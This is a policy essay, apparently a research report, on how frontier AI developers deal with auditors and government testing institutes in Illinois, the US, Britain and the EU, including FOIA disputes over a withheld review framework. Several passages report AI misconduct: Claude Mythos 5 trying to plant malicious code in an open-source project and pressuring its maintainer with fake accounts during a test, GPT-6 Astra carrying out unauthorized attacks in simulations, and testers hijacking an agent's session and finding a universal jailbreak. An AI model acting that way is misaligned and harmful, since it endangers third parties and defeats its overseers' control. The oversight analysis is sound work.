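The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts of the people who worked on the report. A job offer from the developer to an auditor should therefore appear there. The developer could not lawfully redact the offer just because it was embarrassing, since the Act allows redactions only to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

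Illinois has no equivalent of the ban on coercing an auditor, but it may partly ban misleading one. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and the text does not limit this to public statements. Making such a statement to an auditor in a private meeting would arguably break the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the rule would not cover a truthful threat to replace an auditor who gives the company a failing result.

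### Access without notes

The auditor can demand all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents the developer published in redacted form. But the developer may impose security rules to protect its secrets or public safety. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, require confidentiality, and restrict note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing materials.

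Some restrictions on copying and note-taking make sense for a document that would help a thief steal a model, but they could also keep auditors from making the kind of records that financial auditing depends on. If an auditor can't take notes on a document, a second auditor will have trouble checking whether the first understood it. In the day-12 example, the developer could show the evaluator its account settings on a screen and refuse to hand over a copy.

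The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and established auditing standards require working papers. An auditor could argue that this phrase entitles it to keep proper records, and the developer could answer that the more specific power to restrict notes takes precedence. The Illinois General Assembly did not name a standard-setter or explain how the two provisions fit together, and nobody will test the question until the first audits in 2028. The simplest solution may be for the auditor to keep its notes in a locked room at the developer's office, where a later reviewer could read them.

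An auditor who faces unreasonable restrictions can at least disclose them. The report must describe the methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. A financial auditor in the same position would also have to tell the audit committee, and might have to qualify the opinion or withdraw.

### The published report and the missing drafts

Besides conflicts and methods, the audit report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the requirements, any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement. It must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, a list of the people involved and the lead auditor's signature.

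Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must also keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward.

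State officials can ask for the report, but the Act gives them access "with redactions", so they may not see much more than the public does. Another provision, however, exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. A clear right to the full report would have been better, because officials cannot tell from a redacted copy whether the developer hid a trade secret or a criticism.

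The Act does not address drafts. The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and nothing prevents the auditor from sharing earlier versions with the developer and arguing about them for months. The public would not see any criticisms the auditor dropped during that time.

Illinois does not require anyone to log communications between developer and auditor, and it does not limit what they may discuss. It also does not expressly require the auditor to keep working papers. The Act mentions working papers only to exempt them from public-records requests if they reach the state.

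### California, New York and the European Union

The three state laws are otherwise very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer could comply by describing a very modest use of third parties. Because neither law requires an audit, neither sets rules on an auditor's pay or independence.

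The European Union asks for more outside testing, but only from developers that sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they chose their evaluator or used none.

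The Code's one real restriction on what reaches the developer is that a signatory may not store and analyze the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Like the similar promise that Britain's AISI has sought, this protects the test questions but does not restrict private conversations between the developer and the evaluator.

| | Illinois | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
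|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | None required, but developers describe their use of third parties | Independent evaluation, with exceptions, for companies that sign |
| Pay tied to the result | Forbidden | No rule | No specific rule |
| Limits on information | Developer may restrict the auditor's notes and copies | No rule | Developer may not analyze test traffic without permission |
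| Duty to log contact | None | None | None |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure by developers to independent verification. That is fair, but the verification will depend on private conversations between the developer and the auditor, which the law leaves almost entirely up to them.

### Proposals for an overseer of AI auditors

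The most detailed plan for filling these gaps is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and many co-authors published in January 2026. It proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and that both sides use standard engagement terms so that a company cannot shop for a favorable auditor. It also calls for cooling-off periods before auditors can join developers or developers' staff can become auditors. These waiting periods would be hard on a field with few qualified people, many of whom have worked at a developer or might want to.

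The paper proposes giving developers structured opportunities to correct factual errors while keeping auditors' conclusions free of undue influence. That is the right aim, although corrections and arguments are hard to separate in practice. A structured process would at least leave a dated record of each correction that someone could check later.

Brundage and his co-authors also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit's standards would need final government approval, and it could hold auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation. It could also decide whether an Illinois auditor may keep notes, and inspect the files to see why a criticism disappeared. It would become a target, as the PCAOB did when KPMG sought its inspection lists, so it would need strict rules for its own staff from the beginning.

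Some of the co-authors work for organizations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. But the plan would also subject them to inspection, so I don't think their interest is a strong reason to doubt it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also treats who pays as an urgent question, and calls for alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial, which paid pollution auditors from a central fund, supports trying this. Most of the other proposals would discipline auditors but still let developers choose and pay them.

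The best-known draft in Congress is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there before Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without a license requirement, new evaluators could start work more easily, which matters while there are so few. But nobody could revoke the license of an evaluator who gave in to pressure and hid it.

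The leaked draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator's findings might then become evidence in a lawsuit between the developer and the government, in which neither could speak to the judge privately about the case. Any records of their earlier conversations with the evaluator could also be disclosed.

The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal law had no audit requirement, the Illinois audit requirement would still apply unless Congress expressly overrode it or a court found that the two laws conflicted.

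## How government testing institutes deal with developers

Government testing institutes have no equivalent of the Illinois audit law. CAISI and Britain's AISI work under voluntary agreements with developers, which largely set what each side may see and publish. The European Union's AI Office has legal power over developers, and its officials must follow rules on disclosing their meetings with companies.

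### The US agreements

The US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the institute had renegotiated the earlier two to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

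The announcement describes the contact only in outline. Developers frequently give models with reduced or missing safeguards to CAISI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and cover research, pre-release tests and post-release tests. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The same office therefore measures a company's model, suggests improvements and represents the government to the company. A developer that disputes a score with CAISI may soon need the same people's help with something else.

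Officials from other agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Their involvement makes sense because most of the government's specialists in nuclear, biological and cyber weapons work outside CAISI. But some of the people who hear a developer frankly explain a weakness may come from agencies that buy AI models or could restrict them. CAISI itself belongs to the Commerce Department, which has used export controls against Anthropic. NIST's announcement mentions no limit on passing a developer's explanations to other officials. A contact log for a US test should therefore record who spoke to the developer and who in the government received the information.

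NIST has not published the agreements or most of CAISI's evaluations, so outsiders can't check whether a developer may see the findings early, ask for changes or stop publication. CAISI has good reason to withhold a report on how a model without safeguards helps with a weapon. The case for withholding the agreements is much weaker, since a clause about who may edit a report would hardly help an attacker.

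CAISI has published some work jointly with UK AISI. *Updates on AISI's work*, the British institute's index of its publications, includes joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. Moonshot has no announced agreement with CAISI, so the institutes had less of a relationship to protect when they published that result.

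### How Britain's institute works with developers

Besides planning its tests in advance, AISI set out three levels of testing in 2024. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, AISI adds manual testing. If that reveals something serious, AISI investigates more deeply, which can take several weeks. AISI described this as an ideal it was still working toward. If it can follow the scheme, whether testing continues will depend on the findings, so a developer with an approaching launch date will have less to negotiate.

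AISI aims to report to the developer before release, when the developer can still change the model in response to a finding. In return, it wants the developer's internal test results so that it can calibrate its own. A large gap between the two may indicate a faulty test setup. The exchange can also make the results look more alike than they should. An evaluator will probably search hard for a mistake if its score is lower than the developer's, but may stop looking if the scores match. AISI could reduce this problem by recording its first result before it looks at the developer's.

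In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a company about findings that might involve national security. Inside the institute, it limits knowledge of each test to named lists of staff and uses separate code names for the company and the exercise. These precautions protect the developer's secrets, but they also mean that few colleagues can notice if a testing team has become too accommodating to the developer.

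Much of this contact is continuous. UK AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for their willingness to sabotage safety research, as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it and CAISI announced partnerships with Microsoft on the same day. When an institute tests one snapshot after another, the engagements are hard to separate, so a log kept only for the period of each published report would miss much of the contact.

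AISI does publish results that its partners would not have chosen to release. On September 28, 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Astra had already been out for more than three weeks, so outsiders could not use the finding to influence the launch. Readers also can't tell from the index which findings AISI decided to keep private.

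### What the companies fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of working with both institutes. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and use software for a person. CAISI's testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining these flaws with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some of them by making engineering fixes and training its filters further.

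Anthropic described frequent technical discussions with government testers and daily communication channels during critical phases. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic decided that blocking this technique would not be enough and restructured its safeguards.

These repairs are good evidence for allowing private contact. If CAISI had been required to publish each flaw before discussing it with OpenAI, attackers could have read about it before the company fixed it. The accounts are less useful for judging how often contact leads to a repair, because the companies chose the examples, and a developer that had ignored a warning would have little reason to write about it.

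### Repairing a model and reporting on it

AISI says the benefits of outside testing include independent checks of companies' claims and constructive partnership with developers. These benefits can conflict. If testers find 12 ways around a filter and the developer blocks all 12 before launch, the institute could truthfully report that the released model has no known weaknesses. But readers would learn more if the report said that testers found 12 in two weeks and that the last few took no longer to find than the first, which would suggest that many more remain.

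The developer will usually prefer the shorter version, and the institute has reasons to agree. It may have promised to protect details of the safeguards, and it needs the developer's engineers to keep speaking frankly. An institute that suggests a repair and then tests it is also partly checking its own work.

Separating the two jobs completely would waste scarce expertise, because testers who have spent months attacking a safeguard are often the best people to judge whether a repair works. A more practical rule would be to publish the results from before and after the repair, and have someone who did not advise on the repair run the final test. Developers might accept this more readily than they expect to. OpenAI's one-day repair, for example, makes the company look competent, although readers also learn that the flaw existed.

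A testing institute can wait to publish a flaw until the developer has fixed it. Software security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it later, often after an agreed deadline. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It should work well for a specific bug but is less suited to a weakness that the developer doesn't know how to fix, because waiting for a repair could keep the finding private indefinitely.

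### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

During a hacking test run by Britain's AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI and Anthropic both investigated. Each had a stake in the findings, because Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had given it open internet access without monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

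UK AISI published its first account on August 4. According to its *Incident Report*, it had already notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with the site to remove what the model left behind and inform the users the model had contacted. AISI explained that it could switch off developers' hacking filters because it was a "trusted testing partner", and said it would continue investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's first public statement was similarly cooperative. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the company as looking forward to "partnering with the UK AISI to learn more" while it carried out its own investigation.

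The two organizations then published separate analyses on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls AISI's report "independent", and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that Anthropic did its analysis independently. But the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), says that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and that both groups shared and discussed findings. A few researchers on each side could read the full test transcripts, and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information.

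These statements are compatible if "independent" means that each side did its own analysis and wrote its own conclusions. The statements don't rule out one side influencing the other. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had partly attributed this incident and three others to "motivated reasoning", in which the model may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. AISI's October report found support for this explanation and used the same phrase. AISI ran its own experiments, so it could well have reached this conclusion alone. But Anthropic had proposed the idea first, and the reports' agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the researchers had never spoken.

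The figures also agree. AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, including one run with an OpenAI model. That implies nine runs with Mythos 5, and Anthropic counted nine among the 43 runs with that model. The match is a useful check for clerical errors, though both organizations were counting from the same records.

Anthropic investigated all nine runs, while AISI concentrated on the most serious one. AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them, including some from OpenAI. Anthropic would have had more trouble making that comparison because it does not control its rivals' models. AISI concluded that the faults it had identified were especially pronounced in Mythos 5 but also occurred in other models. It published this unflattering comparison despite cooperating closely with Anthropic.

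Cooperation also had limits. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's safety training had carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they left this open because answering it would require detailed information about the training process. This explanation may matter most for preventing another incident, and only Anthropic could easily check it.

AISI agreed to give METR the transcripts and access it needed for an independent review, and Anthropic had also announced plans for a METR review. METR is a sensible choice, although it too depends on Anthropic for access to models and internal evidence. METR could ask AISI and Anthropic for a dated list of the findings they exchanged and any conclusions they changed afterward, so that readers could see which parts of the October reports the two had reached separately.

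### Anthropic's new conditions for testers

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside organizations' hacking tests of its pre-release models. When it resumed them in August, it asked every organization that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The test environment should have no internet access by default. Evaluators should confirm that each challenge is solvable, state in every prompt what the model may and may not do, and monitor the test in real time.

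These demands are reasonable and resemble the changes AISI had already promised on August 4, including tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. But they give the developer more influence over test design. If an evaluator needs internet access for a pre-release model, Anthropic will work with it to decide whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its limits. The evaluator might have to explain much of its plan to get that approval.

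The conditions also change what the test measures. AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet, partly because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need such instructions. The incident showed that this assumption was wrong. A test that spells out every limit is safer, but it can't show what a model will do when a user forgets to set one. Evaluators should publish any such conditions they accept, or readers may credit a later model with better behavior when it only had clearer instructions. They could still test models without the instructions in a fully simulated environment, as AISI did in its follow-up.

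### Who gets a model first

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only US organizations had access at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include others. This explanation is plausible and there is no evidence against it, though a reader might suspect retaliation because the release came a month after AISI's incident report. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

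Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official described it as the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). By October 11 the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

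AISI seems to have lost time more than access. Its October 23 report includes tests of Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models covered by the White House request. AISI tested both with their hacking filters off and their full written reasoning visible, but it could no longer influence either model's original release.

The decisive conversation about this delay was between the developers and the White House, so a log of contact between AISI and the developers would have shown that no model arrived, but not why. The log should therefore also record any outside instruction that delays or narrows a test, and name the office that gave it. An institute may not know the reason for the instruction, but the developer does and could supply it unless the government forbids this.

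Anthropic still describes its relationship with AISI as important. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee on December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company looked forward to continuing its work with the institute. In the same letter, White declined to give the committee the unredacted version of METR's report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Members of Parliament who want to examine private contact between AISI and developers may get further by asking AISI, which is part of a government department.

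### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act if the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies with the law, or if the Office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses access. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

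Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary demands, but it also lets the developer argue privately that no evaluation is needed. The Act does not require the Office to publish what the developer said.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect confidential information such as trade secrets and source code. Developers can therefore share sensitive evidence with less fear of a leak, but an expert working for the AI Office will have less freedom to publish than an evaluator that negotiates its own terms.

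The Commission's lobbying rules are the closest thing these institutions have to a public contact log. Since January 2025, Commission managers, down to heads of unit, have had to publish minutes of their meetings with interest representatives, including companies and trade associations. Earlier rules covered only the most senior officials. The Commission can withhold information to protect commercial secrets, investigations and other sensitive interests.

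These rules would probably miss most contact about a test. They apply to managers, while the developer's engineers would mainly talk to technical staff. They also exclude meetings that are part of an administrative procedure under EU law, and an evaluation under Article 92 would probably count as one. The public might therefore learn that a developer met a head of unit about future guidance, but not that it called a tester to dispute a score. The Commission could close much of this gap by publishing a summary of contacts after each evaluation, with confidential details removed.

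### International guidance on what evaluators should record

The US, Britain and the EU also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and institutions. In *Best Practice*, its joint guidance for outside evaluators, the network asks them to decide what they want to measure before they start and to refer to that aim in their reports. It also suggests keeping test questions or answers private.

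Its most useful advice for private contact is about changes made during a test. An evaluator may need to reword prompts that a model refuses or adjust the scoring. If it does this repeatedly, it should document what it changed, why, and how the changes affected the results, so that others can judge whether the final version was a fair test.

The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out safeguard testing, AI agents and the interpretation of results, all of which developers and evaluators often argue about. Evaluators could easily use the same method for these. In the day-12 example, the evaluator would record the missing filter and how adding it changed the score, but the guidance would not require it to record that the developer had phoned to ask for the change. Evaluators could record this with very little extra work by adding a field for who proposed each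 change.

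## The unpublished US review framework and the requests for its records

In August 2026 the White House finished writing rules for how developers and the US government should deal with each other before a model's release, and decided not to publish them. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The government found 30 records and withheld them all, but it had to list them. The list is the best public evidence of what the government and the developers have put in writing.

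### From the June order to the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Under the framework, a developer would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model, and selected "trusted partners" would also get the model before its general release.

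On June 12, long before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export control letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the company had ninety minutes to comply, that access to both models stopped worldwide, and that the department had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Trusted partners chosen by the government got Mythos 5 back first, and the department lifted all the controls on June 30. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

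According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. Nobody has published the edits, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies fixed an unworkable procedure or weakened its requirements.

On August 3 an official confirmed to reporters that the framework was complete and said it was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went through it with a select group of companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

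Reporters have learned some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks and leaves out open models, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), drawing on press reports, says that officials from several parts of the administration would examine the model in a high-security environment that logs access to it, and that the developer's employees would have restricted access during the 30 days.

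That last rule could make private contact more important. Engineers without access to the model would have to rely on what officials tell them to diagnose a faulty test setup. The access log would record who used the model, but not who discussed the result by phone.

The unpublished text may cover some of these questions. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to set out confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and limits on how the government may use what it receives. If it does, those terms are the closest thing the US has to official rules on contact during a pre-release test.

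### How a records request works

An agency normally has 20 business days to answer a FOIA request. It must release what it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if only part of a record is exempt, it must release the rest. A requester with an urgent need to inform the public can ask for expedited processing, and the agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether to grant it.

Requesters who are refused can sue. The judge reviews the decision afresh, and the agency has to justify withholding the records, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. The agency usually supplies a "Vaughn index" (named after a 1973 case), which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it.

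Agencies often miss these deadlines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took 171 days on average to complete even a simple request. That is more than five times as long as a 30-day model review.

Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) on August 7 to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the framework's legal authority. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July for companies and agencies to share and fix software vulnerabilities.

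ONCD replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records, with an index of anything withheld, by September 30. In mid-September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what was left:

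- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programs

Protect Democracy had dropped its broader request for the names of participating companies. A narrower request is quicker to process, and the group wanted the records before the next round of decisions in Congress. The government answered on October 30, twelve weeks after the original request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

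### The withheld records and the four exemptions

The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, covers 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

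Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. An official described the framework as unclassified in August, which makes the exemption harder to claim but doesn't rule it out. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets an agency classify a record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, but a court could reasonably ask when the framework was classified, who decided that, and what had changed since August.

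On the public evidence, Exemption 3 is the government's weakest ground for withholding the records. It applies when another law requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies report computer threats to the government without the reports becoming public. In the bill text published by the U.S. Congress, the secrecy clause covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" provided to the federal government. But the government gave the framework to the companies, and a list of customers does not describe a threat. The government might argue that giving partners early access is itself a defensive measure.

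Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The government says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. That is a good reason to hide the names but a weaker one to hide everything else, since the messages also record the government's own decisions about whom to clear. With the names blacked out, they could still show how many partners each lab had and whether officials gave reasons. The government says it could not separate out anything for release, a strong claim about 46 pages of correspondence.

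Exemption 5 protects an agency's internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the President. It clearly covers the draft executive order, because the order was a draft and included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The case for withholding the finished framework is weaker, because courts generally don't let agencies use this exemption to hide rules they have adopted, and officials had already shown the framework to outside companies. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because the government had circulated it too widely to claim that privilege.

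Even without the records' contents, the index shows that messages about trusted partners began on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing customers before they had finished the rules for it. The only record the government cites on its legal authority is a draft written nine days before the President signed the order. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. There may be no written terms, or the search may have missed them.

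In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### Ex parte rules and the 2015 cyber law

The 2015 Act also has a clause on private contact, 6 U.S.C. § 1504(d)(4). Under this clause, giving the government a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure under the Act "shall not be subject to" any agency rule or judicial doctrine about ex parte communications with a decision-making official. A company that finds hackers in a power grid can therefore warn the regulator at once, even if the regulator is deciding a case about that company.

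The clause covers handing over information but does not mention discussing what it means. It also covers only certain kinds of information. The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control. Guidance from CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, also addresses the need for a cybersecurity purpose and the removal of unrelated personal information.

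If OpenAI itself had discovered the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and reported them to CAISI, the clause would probably have covered the report, because the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session. It would not cover a call from OpenAI to argue that CAISI had scored the agent too harshly. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a report of a trick that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus. The Act describes security controls as protecting computer systems and the information on them, and a filter on dangerous biology mainly protects people outside the computer.

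The clause also mentions agency rules and judicial doctrines but not statutes, so it may not lift the ban on private contact in formal proceedings, which is a statute (5 U.S.C. § 557(d)). Congress named FOIA's section number in the preceding clause, which suggests it would have named § 557(d) if it had meant to override it. The opposing argument is that lifting the rules agencies wrote to carry out the ban would make little sense if the ban itself stayed in force. No AI case has tested this question, and none could at present, because ex parte rules don't apply to voluntary tests. It would matter if Congress created a license to release AI models, because a developer could then try to use a vulnerability report to start a private conversation with the officials deciding on its license. An agency could limit this by accepting such reports through staff who have no part in the decision.

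The Act itself is close to expiring. It lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions. The latest runs to December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). In October, a long-term renewal was stuck in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insisted on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

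If the Act lapses, its protections will still cover information companies shared before then, but not new reports. A senior official acknowledged at GOLD EAGLE's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress therefore has to decide whether to renew protections for a program whose terms the public has not seen.

### The companies' joint edits and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

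While FOIA and the 2015 Act deal with information the government already has, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 deals with how it gets advice. If the President or an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain recommendations, and the group includes outsiders, it needs a charter and members with fairly balanced points of view. It must announce its meetings, generally hold them in public and keep detailed minutes. Anyone can inspect its papers, subject to the FOIA exemptions, but officials can close part of a meeting to protect national security or trade secrets.

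If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google formed such a committee when they edited the draft framework, the White House should have followed these rules. There is some support for the view that they formed one, since ONCD reportedly chose the three companies and sent them a government document, and they answered together. Three of the largest developers are not a balanced group. A smaller developer or a consumer group might have objected to the same passages for opposite reasons, and Congress wanted advisory committees to include that kind of disagreement.

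The courts have read the Act narrowly, however. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court considered an American Bar Association committee that regularly gave the Justice Department its opinion of potential judges. Although the department plainly used the committee in the everyday sense, the court held that the Act did not apply because the association had formed the committee itself and the government did not control it. The three companies could make the same argument if they had decided on their own to answer jointly.

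In a 1993 case about President Clinton's health care task force, the D.C. Circuit added the requirement that a group give advice as a group. The court looked for an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. The companies had a purpose, but one shared set of edits is weak evidence of an organized structure. The August 4 meeting is an even weaker case, because officials were presenting a framework they had already finished.

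On the known facts, the Act probably doesn't apply, and the joint edits were ordinary lobbying by invitation. That could change if ONCD asked the three for an agreed position, or if it keeps calling them together. The emails sent with the draft would help show whether ONCD asked for an agreed position. Even if the Act applied, it would cover policy advice, not the technical calls that developers and testers make about a particular model.

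### The arguments over secrecy

The government has a good case for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could train its model to score just below it. Hackers could use a published list of trusted partners to find companies that hold a powerful model nobody else has, and rivals could use it to identify a developer's best customers. Because the framework is voluntary, developers who expected their customer lists to leak might also stop submitting models.

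In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House stressed that labs would share models voluntarily and said that the government was not overseeing all new models. On this view, the framework is closer to a private agreement than to a regulation, and the public has less claim to read it.

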